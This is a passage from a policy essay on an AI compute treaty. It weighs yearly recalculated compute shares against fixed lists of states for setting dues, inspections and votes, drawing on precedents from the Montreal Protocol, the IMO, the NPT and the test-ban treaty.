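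A treaty could base a state's duties and votes on the same number, so that exaggerating it would increase the state's duties and understating it would reduce its votes. James Madison made this argument in 1788 for basing both a state's taxes and its seats in Congress on a single population count. The approach works only if the two incentives are about equally strong, because a government that feared inspections much more than it valued a vote would still hide chips.

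### One rule over five years

Suppose an AI treaty has these settings:

- The treaty body counts installed chips on four unannounced dates in the year to 30 September and averages each state's four shares.
- It publishes the result in December, and the next calendar year's dues follow from it.
- The share used for dues can rise by at most one percentage point a year.
- A state enters the upper tier when its average reaches 2% and leaves when it falls below 0.8%. Inspections start on 1 July, after six months' notice.

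An invented state, E, has an average share of 0.3% when it signs. Its share keeps doubling for three more years, then grows more slowly and later falls. The treaty's inspectorate costs $200 million a year.

| Year | E's average share | Share used for dues | Dues | Dues with a three-year average instead | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% | 0.3% | $0.6 million | $0.35 million | Lower |
| 2 | 1.2% | 0.6% | $1.2 million | $0.7 million | Lower |
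| 3 | 2.4% | 1.2% | $2.4 million | $1.4 million | Lower |
| 4 | 3.6% | 2.2% | $4.4 million | $2.8 million | Upper |
| 5 | 2.7% | 3.2% | $6.4 million | $4.8 million | Upper |

E pays $15 million over the five years, about 71% of the $21 million it would have owed if each payment were based on that year's share. The three-year average would collect about $10 million, or 48%, and would put E in the upper tier a year later, when its share was already falling. Even under the faster rule, inspectors first arrive about 18 months after E's share passes 2%. If the parties worry about what a state might do in those months, they would need a shorter notice period.

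To stay out of the upper tier in year 4, E would have to keep about a sixth of its chips disconnected or abroad for the entire preceding counting period, because it wouldn't know the dates of the counts. That would be a much greater sacrifice than doing so for a single day in December.

If the negotiators had instead listed every state with at least a 2% share at signature, E would not be on the list, so it would owe no dues and receive no inspections in any of the five years. If they had printed each state's starting share in an annex and divided the costs in proportion to those shares, E would pay $0.6 million a year, or $3 million in all.

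The difference continues after E stops growing. If E's stock stays level from year 5 while the world's grows 2.5-fold a year, its average share is about 1.1% in year 6 and 0.4% in year 7. Under the rule, E then leaves the upper tier at the start of year 8. A review conference that added E to the fixed list in year 5 would have to meet again to remove it.

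## Can a formula change a state's duties without its fresh consent?

In the five-year example, state E's dues rose from $0.6 million to $6.4 million and inspectors arrived in year 4, although its parliament voted only once, to approve the treaty. International law allows this as long as E accepted the formula when it joined. A domestic court may still decline to enforce the new figure, and a legislature may refuse to pay it. Some parliaments might reject the treaty from the start because they can't tell what they are agreeing to.

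### Consent to a rule

Under Article 34 of the 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a treaty creates no obligations for an outside state without that state's consent. A treaty body could publish the UAE's share of world compute every year, but the UAE would have no duties under the treaty if it had never joined.

Article 11 of the convention lets states consent to a treaty by signature, ratification, a few other listed acts, or "any other means if so agreed". Under Article 40, an amendment binds only the parties that accept it, unless the treaty provides otherwise. Drafters can therefore provide that a yearly calculation changes each party's duties. A state that ratifies such a treaty has also accepted the later results, much as a tenant who signs a lease linked to inflation has accepted later rent increases.

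### Four routes, from slowest to fastest

| Route | Who decides | Time from adoption | Can one state stay out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amendment with ratification | Each state, by its own procedure | Two years to 17 | Often, by not ratifying |
| Tacit acceptance | A two-thirds vote, then silence from most states | 16 to 24 months | Yes under the ship pollution treaty, by objecting in time |
| Montreal adjustment | The parties, by consensus or a special majority | Eight to ten months | Only by leaving |
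| Automatic figure | Nobody, once the formula is in force | Months after the data arrive | Only by leaving |

**Amendment with ratification** can be slow even when little is at stake. In November 1991 the Assembly of the International Maritime Organization (IMO) voted to give its committee on port formalities a permanent place in the organisation's founding convention. The change took effect 17 years later, on 7 December 2008 (IMO 1991), because two thirds of the members had to accept it first. It then bound every member, including those that had never accepted it. A member that objected could leave on the day the change took effect by giving notice a year earlier.

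Under the Montreal Protocol, an amendment binds only the states that ratify it, so parties can have different duties for years. UNEP's *Status of ratification, accession, acceptance or approval of the agreements* (2008) shows that 144 of the protocol's 193 parties had accepted its 1999 amendment nine years later. China, Saudi Arabia and Qatar were among the 49 that had not. If an AI treaty updated its shares this way, the fastest-growing states could keep their old shares by not ratifying the change.

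Under **tacit acceptance**, silence counts as agreement. The climate convention uses this procedure for its annexes. According to IMO's *Conventions*, governments adopted six sets of amendments to the 1960 convention on safety at sea between 1966 and 1973, but none received enough acceptances to take effect. The IMO then turned to tacit acceptance. Under the 1974 version of the convention, an amendment to most of the technical annexes takes effect unless objections come from more than a third of the parties, or from parties with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. The process generally takes 18 to 24 months.

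The treaty on pollution from ships, MARPOL, has a similar rule. Two thirds of the parties voting must adopt a change, and governments then have at least ten months to object. If too few object to block the change, it takes effect six months later for everyone except the objectors, as the IMO explains. An AI treaty could not safely copy either the blocking rule or the exemption for objectors. If parties with half the world's compute could block a change, the United States could do so alone. The exemption would let any state whose share had risen escape its new figure by objecting.

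Parties to the Montreal Protocol cannot individually opt out of adjustments, which Article 2(9) allows them to make to the size and timing of cuts in chemicals the protocol already controls. The secretariat circulates a proposal six months before the meeting, and the parties try to reach consensus. As a last resort they can vote, and the change needs two thirds of those voting, including a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. It binds all parties six months after the depositary notifies them. The Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the Montreal Protocol* (1993) also includes the original 1987 test, under which the two-thirds majority had to represent at least half of the parties' consumption. That test favoured the largest users, and the parties later replaced it with the double majority.

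Adjustments can take effect quickly. The parties adopted one set in Vienna on 7 December 1995, the depositary sent out the notice on 5 February 1996, and most of the changes took effect for every party on 5 August, eight months after adoption, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996).

In Copenhagen in November 1992, the parties to the Montreal Protocol adopted both adjustments to existing duties and an amendment that added new chemicals. The adjustments bound every party by 22 September 1993. The amendment took effect in June 1994 for the first states to ratify it, but China did not accept it until 2003 and Russia until 2005. Adjustments are fast partly because they can tighten an existing duty but not create a new kind of duty, which still needs ratification.

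**Automatic figures** need no decision after the treaty takes effect. The best example is a binding limit in the 2016 Kigali Amendment. For the group that includes India and the Gulf states, the limit from 2028 to 2031 is

average HFC consumption in 2024, 2025 and 2026 + 65% of an older baseline for the chemicals that HFCs replaced

The text published by the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office contains the formula and the later percentage cuts but could not contain the tonnages. When Saudi Arabia joined in 2025, at most one of the three years had ended. Reports for 2026 are due by 30 September 2027, so these states may learn their exact limits only three months before the limits apply.

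States therefore accept unknown limits as well as unknown bills. But each state largely controls its own Kigali baseline, and using more HFCs in the baseline years gives it a higher limit. A compute share also depends on what other countries do, and a larger share brings heavier duties. Consent to Kigali suggests that states might accept a compute formula, but the evidence is probably weaker than it looks.

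### When states fight over the route

Tacit acceptance worked for about 50 years on mostly technical rules, but some governments objected when the IMO tried to use it for a charge on ships' greenhouse gas emissions. Governments approved the draft, called the Net-Zero Framework, in April 2025 and met that October to adopt it. The United States, Saudi Arabia and other opponents then pushed for explicit acceptance, which would have made the charge easier to block, according to Lloyd's List's *US tries to hobble NZF with late bid to change acceptance rules*.

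The choice of procedure mattered because the text had fixed dates that assumed tacit acceptance. The shipowners' association BIMCO explained in *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025) that with explicit acceptance, some dates might have passed before the rules took effect, if they ever did. The governments never voted on the procedure. Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn, and a majority agreed to stop for a year.

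Before the next round of talks, several delegations argued that mandatory payments fall outside the relevant annex, according to Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week* (2026). On 4 December 2026 governments deferred the decision a second time, as the World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) reports. They will continue negotiating from a weaker text that delays the measures until 2029 at the earliest, according to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026).

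Most of the opposition was to the charge itself, and better drafting would not have removed it. But opponents could also object on procedural grounds because the treaty did not clearly provide for such a charge. An AI treaty should state from the start which duties change with the yearly figures, especially if they include payments.

### What an American court made of later decisions

A change can bind the United States under international law without being enforceable in its courts. The leading case is the D.C. Circuit's *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), which concerned methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer.

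In 1997 the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed that developed countries would stop producing and using methyl bromide by 2005, except for "critical uses" that the parties approved. In March 2004 they allowed the United States 8,942 tonnes for such uses, with up to 7,659 tonnes from new production and the rest from stocks. Their decisions called on governments to take account of available stocks and keep use to the feasible minimum. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then authorised the full 7,659 tonnes of new production without subtracting the stocks, which may have been large enough to cover the whole allowance. It also let other users draw on the stocks. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued.

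The group lost. The court held that the parties' decisions were "not 'law' within the meaning of the Clean Air Act" and that federal courts could not enforce them. It described the protocol's clause on critical uses as an agreement to agree, with no conditions for a court to interpret. Judge Randolph reasoned that if the Senate approved a treaty with France and Germany to save fuel, and officials from the three countries later agreed on a limit of 45 miles per hour, nobody would think that American speed limits had changed.

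Randolph also saw a constitutional problem. If the decisions were law, Congress had either handed lawmaking power to an international body or allowed treaty amendments without the president's signature and the Senate's approval. The court avoided ruling on this by reading the decisions as political commitments. It pointed out that the other parties had not started the protocol's non-compliance procedure against the United States.

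The holding does not cover adjustments to the protocol, because both sides accepted that these decisions were not adjustments. The Clean Air Act defines the protocol to include adjustments that the parties adopt, so Congress had accepted some future changes in advance. The court did not disturb that, although its constitutional concern might apply to adjustments too. The ruling also left the government free to comply with the decisions. Any international duty remains, because under Article 27 of the Vienna Convention a state can't use its domestic law as an excuse for breaking a treaty.

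A compute share would probably fare better than the methyl bromide conditions if the treaty contained the formula, because the yearly figure would then only need to be calculated. A share that the parties negotiated each year would look more like an agreement to agree. The safest course is for Congress to pass a law requiring an agency to apply the latest published share, up to a stated maximum. Payments would still need congressional funding. Since the mid-1990s, Congress has usually capped what the United States pays for UN peacekeeping at 25%, below the UN's rate, and the difference has built up as arrears.

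### Other legal systems

The Czech Republic used a notice for a later set of adjustments, which the parties adopted in September 2007 and which took effect on 14 May 2008. The Czech Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Sdělení Ministerstva zahraničních věcí o přijetí úprav článků 2F a 5* cited Article 2(9)(d) of the protocol, announced that the adjustments applied to the country from the same day, and published the English text with a Czech translation. Under the Czech constitution, a published treaty that parliament has approved is part of domestic law and prevails over a conflicting statute. An adjustment to such a treaty may therefore carry more weight in a Czech court than it would in an American court without an implementing statute.

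In Britain, a treaty changes domestic law only through legislation, but Parliament can legislate in advance for later changes to the treaty. Since 2015, ministers have been able to write shipping regulations that refer to an international text as amended over time, so later amendments apply without new regulations. The government still informs Parliament, as it did in June 2026 with the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Amendments to the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea* (2026). A recalculated share would need a similar arrangement, although a new standard for lifeboats is much easier to accept in advance than larger payments or more inspections.

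### Can a parliament approve a burden it cannot see?

A parliament is supposed to weigh what a treaty costs before approving it, but under a formula nobody knows the cost in advance, because a country's share depends on other countries' chips as well as its own. In the three-country example, C has 1 million of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents and pays $10 million. If A scrapped half of its 16 million, C's share would rise from 5% to 8.3% and its bill to $16.7 million, even though C had added no chips. C's voters could fairly complain that nobody had asked them about the increase.

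**Ceilings** are the most direct reply, because they limit an unknown burden. E's treaty lets the share used for dues rise by at most one percentage point a year. Starting from 0.3% of a $200 million budget, E's parliament could have worked out that five years of dues would cost at most $23 million. E actually paid $15 million. This works only if the budget is capped too, since doubling the budget would double every bill. Inspections need a separate limit, such as a maximum number of visits or days a year.

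Legislatures can also limit how strictly a treaty applies at home. After the 1997 adjustment, Congress ordered the EPA to phase out methyl bromide on a schedule "not more stringent than" the protocol's as it stood on 21 October 1998. The United States had accepted a procedure for tightening limits, but Congress stopped any further tightening for this chemical from taking effect automatically at home. Other governments would have reason to worry if the largest compute holder in an AI treaty did the same.

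Notice periods give a parliament time to find money, pass laws or object, and review clauses let it reconsider the formula. The IMO's proposed shipping charge included a review every five years. Five years is rather long to wait for the first review of a compute formula, but annual reviews would reopen the bargaining that the formula is supposed to avoid.

### Leaving as the last safeguard

The ability to withdraw keeps a state's consent real over time, but the treaty needs to provide for it. If a treaty has no withdrawal clause, the Vienna Convention allows a party to leave only if the parties intended to permit withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw, and the party must give at least 12 months' notice. Under Article 44, a party must normally leave the whole treaty, so E could not reject its new share and keep its vote. E would still owe any dues from before its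 exit.

A state could hardly escape its duties by claiming that circumstances had changed. Article 62 allows this only for a fundamental change that the parties did not foresee, and parties that agree to a formula for rising shares plainly foresee the rise. Finke suggests that the argument might work if a country outside the agreement gained a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members have.

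Finke's recommended notice period of four months is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in an earlier study. It would also let E leave its treaty before any inspector arrived, since E learns of its new tier in December and could be out in April. With 12 months' notice, inspectors would have about half a year in the country. The notice period for leaving should therefore be longer than the one for new duties, preferably by enough time for at least one full round of inspections.

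The right to withdraw answers the objection about consent fairly well, but it somewhat undermines the treaty's purpose, because a recalculated share puts the most pressure to leave on the fastest-growing states, which the treaty most needs to keep.

### Who certifies the figures?

The methyl bromide exemptions are a model for checking national figures, but they also show that the parties' final decision can stall. American officials invited applications in May 2002, reviewed them and sent the protocol's secretariat a request for about 10,000 tonnes in February 2003. Two international expert bodies evaluated each country's request and made recommendations. The parties then deadlocked in November 2003 and needed an extra meeting in March 2004, where the United States received about a tenth less than it had requested.

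An AI treaty could copy the first stages. Each government would declare its chips, and a panel of experts would compare the declaration with sales records, customs data and inspection reports, then publish a figure. But the decision came 13 months after the American request. The world's compute stock would grow about 2.7-fold in that time if it kept growing 2.5-fold a year.

The main change should be that the experts' figure takes effect on a fixed date unless a large majority of the parties votes to replace it. If last year's share stayed in force during a deadlock, a state whose share had doubled could halve its dues by stalling. Individual states would also need a way to appeal, and the Kyoto Protocol had a useful procedure for this. When a country's emissions inventory had gaps, expert reviewers could substitute a cautious estimate, and if the country disagreed, the enforcement branch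 of the compliance committee decided.

A state that disputes its dues can pay the published amount and get a refund if it wins. An inspection can't be undone, so appeals against a move into the upper tier should end before inspections begin. E's treaty leaves about six months for this. The appeal panel's ruling might not be enforceable in domestic courts. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that a judgment of the International Court of Justice was not directly enforceable in American courts. Legislatures would therefore have to make the panel's rulings enforceable in the same law that adopts the formula.

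## When is a fixed list the better choice?

A recalculated share needs yearly chip counts, experts to certify them, a panel for appeals and national laws that apply the results. A fixed list needs one agreement on the names, and after that it works even if no one counts chips. Annex I is evidence against fixed lists, but the evidence from two nuclear treaties is more mixed.

### The case for names

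Negotiators who choose a formula have to agree on a unit, an attribution rule, a counting date, an averaging period and a threshold, and every choice changes some country's number. With a list, they can skip those choices and also consider things no chip count measures, such as which country's companies have the best training methods.

Naming countries can also be more exact than setting a compute threshold. Suppose the parties want the treaty to start only when both the United States and China have joined. A list can name those two countries. A rule that members must hold 80% of compute would let the treaty start without China, because the other countries have about 90%. A threshold of 91% would make China's membership necessary, but the small holders, with about 18% in total, could then block the treaty if half of their compute stayed out.

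Once a treaty with a fixed list is in force, an unlisted government can plan a data centre years ahead without watching what other countries build. Nobody gains by disconnecting chips on a counting date or by putting the next site across a border. A list would also still work if the data became too poor to calculate compute shares, for instance if war led the Gulf states to hide their sites.

A fixed list is less accurate because it stays the same when a country builds more compute, but anyone can check it by reading the annex. Finke notes that conditions for relaxing AI limits generally become less accurate as they become easier to verify, and a fixed list is an extreme case.

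It is less certain that governments ratify lists more readily, because knowing that a category is permanent can put a government off. In the late 1960s Australia's prime minister objected to giving up the nuclear option for as long as 25 years without knowing how the region would develop, according to the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World*. Australia did not ratify the Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1973. Finke expects governments' views of AI's risks and benefits to change faster than their views in other fields, which would make a permanent category harder to accept.

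### The 1967 cut-off

Article IX of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), defines the nuclear-weapon states by a cut-off date of 1 January 1967 instead of naming them. Only the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China qualified. The treaty opened for signature 18 months after that date, so no other state could ever qualify.

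The United States and the Soviet Union proposed the cutoff date in August 1967. Timerbaev (1999), in *Russia and Nuclear Nonproliferation, 1945-1968*, explains that without it, a country that built a weapon later could have moved into the nuclear category. States in that category could keep their weapons, and the treaty required only the other states to accept inspections. If the treaty had updated each state's status, it would have rewarded countries for testing a bomb.

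The same reasoning applies to any privilege in an AI treaty. If states in the upper tier could train larger models or sit on the council, recalculating compute shares every year would encourage other states to build enough compute to qualify, while a fixed list would not.

This list has also stayed fairly accurate. Four more countries have nuclear weapons today, but the original five still hold well over nine tenths of the world's warheads, partly because the treaty forbids its other members to acquire any. Annex I went out of date because it did nothing to limit China's growth. An AI treaty that capped national compute stocks or halted chip production would keep each country's share roughly constant, so a fixed list might last for many years. If states remained free to buy chips, the list would go out of date as Annex I did, but faster.

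India stayed out of the treaty and tested a nuclear device in 1974, after the cut-off date for recognition as a nuclear-weapon state. Recognising it would require amending that date, as Outlook India's *Inbuilt Bias* points out, and each of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states can veto an amendment. So can every member of the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which carries out the inspections. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their nuclear exports, agreed to allow nuclear trade with India, according to the Arms Control Association's *The NPT at 50*. India gained much of what it wanted without a change to its status. A country with 5% of the world's compute that was left off an AI treaty's list would probably settle its terms in side deals too, and treaty members outside those deals would have little say in them.

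### Forty-four names and a treaty not in force

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 takes effect 180 days after all 44 states listed in its Annex 2 have ratified it. Thirty years later, it is still not in force.

The names came from a formula that the negotiators ran once. Several governments insisted that the five nuclear-weapon states and three "threshold states", India, Israel and Pakistan, had to ratify first. Others would not accept a list that looked arbitrary or covered only those eight. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Annex 1 to the Treaty*, the compromise had three criteria:

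- The state was a member of the Conference on Disarmament, the negotiating body in Geneva, on 18 June 1996. The conference had decided to add Israel and others the day before.
- It appeared in the IAEA's tables of countries with power or research reactors.
- It had formally taken part in the conference's 1996 session, which kept out the former Yugoslavia, whose succession was in dispute.

The list covered all eight and looked neutral, but it also gave countries such as Bangladesh and Peru a veto. An AI treaty could produce a similarly neutral-looking list by calculating compute shares once and naming the leading states.

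By September 2026, 188 states had signed the test ban and 179 had ratified it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. The treaty cannot take effect until 44 listed states have ratified it, and nine of them are still missing: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States (UNODA's *History of the Treaty*). India objected in 1996 that this rule had no precedent and ran against customary international law, and it blocked consensus in Geneva. Australia then took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it without changing the rule. The US Senate refused its consent in 1999. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023 to "mirror" the American position, according to the Arms Control Association, so a state that has ratified can still withdraw while the others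 wait for the treaty to take effect.

Much of the difficulty with a fixed list comes from its length. If each named state had an independent 95% chance of ratifying, all the states on a list of 44 would ratify only about 10% of the time, while both states on a list of two would do so about 90% of the time. Governments watch one another, so the chances are not independent, but every extra name adds another possible holdout.

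The Non-Proliferation Treaty could take effect once the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and any 40 other states had ratified it. The Soviet Union had first proposed 36 and Mexico 60, and the two superpowers kept the number down to avoid delay. The treaty took effect in 20 months. The same rule would not have brought the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty into force, because the United States still hasn't ratified it. A rule that required only a certain number of ratifications would have worked, since 148 states had ratified by the end of 2008, but the treaty would not have bound the United States or China.

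Patricia Lewis, a former director of the UN's disarmament research institute, wrote in the foreword to Johnson's *Unfinished Business* (2009) that states accepted the test ban treaty's terms because they believed they could not agree on it otherwise. They may well have been right. The ban has worked informally, since North Korea is the only country to have tested this century, most recently in 2017. But the treaty's on-site inspections can't begin until it enters into force, and in late 2025 the United States and Russia both threatened to resume testing (Lederer 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*).

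### Is it fair to charge latecomers?

Newcomers tend to like a fixed list of burdens and dislike a fixed list of privileges. India called the Non-Proliferation Treaty discriminatory for letting five states keep nuclear weapons that the rest had to give up, but in the climate talks it defended a list that spared it from emissions cuts. IDSA's *NPT@50* examines Indian government papers from 1968, which suggest that national interest lay behind India's objection to the treaty, including a wish to keep the nuclear option open. Arguments about fairness still deserve an answer, even when national interest motivates them.

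In the climate talks, the industrialised countries wanted growing countries to move into the category with heavier duties, which diplomats call graduation. Ott and colleagues record that small island states also wanted mandatory emission cuts for all major emitters. The African Group had earlier proposed checking each country's pledge against agreed principles of equity, which is a step towards a formula. On the other side, many developing countries argued from past emissions and also wanted their own cuts to depend on support from richer countries, because adapting to climate change was already using up their resources.

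A compute formula for payments hardly penalises a country for catching up. In the three-country example, C ends up paying $10 a year for each H100-equivalent, the same as A, and an H100 costs about $31,000. C has a much stronger complaint about tiers and limits, because it might face inspectors, and perhaps a ceiling on its stock, at a stage of growth when A faced neither.

A defender of the list could reply that A should owe more because it has benefited for longer. Adding up past compute, as one can add up past emissions, would produce shares much like the current ones. If the stock of chips grows 2.5-fold a year and chips are always equally busy, the latest year accounts for 60% of all computing ever done and the latest two years for 84%. The lasting advantages are profits, market position and know-how, and negotiators may judge these better by naming countries than by counting chips.

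The opposite complaint is that a fixed list exempts rich newcomers. The United Arab Emirates could build several gigawatts of computing capacity and owe nothing, while a listed country whose share had collapsed kept paying. A formula can separate rich latecomers from poor ones by including a low-income discount like the one in the UN scale, which helps India but not the Emirates. Negotiators can make the same distinction in a list, but they may not want to: in Kigali, they put Qatar and India in the same late group.

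### Matching the rule to the duty

| Duty | Rule that fits best | If the rule wrongly leaves a state out | If it wrongly includes a state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibitions | The same for every party | A forbidden training run, which may be irreversible | Little, unless the state had planned such a run |
| Inspection | By site | A large cluster nobody watches | Wasted visits and some exposed secrets |
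| Reporting | Every party | Errors in every other state's share | Some paperwork |
| Payments | Recalculated share | The others overpay until the next bill | A refund |
| Votes | Named seats that expire | Duties without a say | A veto that is hard to take back |

Prohibitions should not depend on a state's size, because one exempt country would be enough to defeat a ban. A country with 0.2% of the world's compute at the end of 2026 would have about 104,000 H100-equivalents, too few to put it on any plausible list. At the per-chip rate in the draft by Scher and colleagues, those chips could reach the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in under three hours. A run of 10^27 FLOP, the highest limit in any of the proposals, would take them less than four months.

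A facility threshold suits inspections because inspectors visit buildings. The Non-Proliferation Treaty partly works this way, since its safeguards in non-nuclear states follow nuclear material wherever it is. Copying its exemption for the listed states would be a serious mistake, because an AI treaty that exempted the United States and China would leave about 82% of the world's compute uninspected.

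Reporting has to be nearly universal under a list too, but a country without large sites could file a one-line return.

A formula is safest for setting payments because, although a refund can't undo a secret training run, it can correct a payment mistake of one percentage point, or $2 million of a $200 million budget.

The choice is harder for votes. If votes followed compute, the United States would have a majority on its own, and every government would have a reason to build more compute. A fixed list avoids both problems, but a state wrongly given a vote can use it to oppose the correction. The test-ban treaty allocates seats on its future council using a list that sorts every country into one of six regions. The parties could add a country to the list by a two-thirds vote if consensus failed, but moving one between regions would always need consensus. That rule is probably too strict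 for an AI council, because a single state could keep an outdated arrangement in place. Giving seats an end date would make the arrangement easier to correct.

### Mixed designs

Drafters could name the United States and China and use a threshold to add other countries. Both would then stay in the upper tier even if China's measured share fell towards 1%, and a fast-growing country could not refuse to move into that tier. However, the two named states would have little reason to keep the threshold or the notice period fair, because neither rule would ever apply to them. Other countries might reasonably see the arrangement as a club that sets conditions for outsiders. Giving the named states and later entrants the same duties would help.

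Another option is a list that expires unless the parties renew it, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty began as one. The superpowers wanted it to be permanent, while Italy and West Germany pressed for a time limit. They compromised on a 25-year term, after which a majority of the parties would extend the treaty either indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. In May 1995 the parties extended it indefinitely. According to Timerbaev, they did so only after the nuclear-weapon states reaffirmed their commitment to eliminate their arsenals. The expiry date thus gave the other states leverage only once, because they gave it up by agreeing to the indefinite extension.

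A compute list would need a term of about three years and a ban on renewing it for longer than that. But Finke warns that an expiry date can become a focal point for lobbying. Each renewal could also fail over an unrelated issue. Goodman (2026) reports in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* that the last three review conferences of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in 2015, 2022 and 2026, each deadlocked over a single regional issue, most recently Iran. The AI treaty could provide that the latest calculated shares apply if the parties miss the renewal date, but it would then need the yearly data, and avoiding that need is one of the list's main attractions.

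The AI treaty could also use facility rules for safety and recalculated shares for payments. The test-ban organisation (CTBTO) already combines a list of sites with cost shares. Its treaty lists 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries, and members divide the costs by an adjusted version of the UN scale. The CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) shows that the organisation had certified 293 of the stations by the end of 2025, even though the treaty is not in force.

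This combination doesn't settle votes or account for the balance of compute between countries, which matters if Gan is right that a pause becomes harder to police as a follower's total compute approaches the leader's. It also depends on members paying their dues. The test-ban organisation collected about 84% of its dollar dues for 2025 by the end of the year, down from 95% for 2024. It could absorb the shortfall, partly because no single member pays most of its budget. In an AI treaty with payments by compute share, the United States would owe about 72% of the dues and could stop most inspections everywhere by withholding them. If members paid one year's budget into a reserve at the start, it would keep the inspectors working while the parties looked for a settlement.
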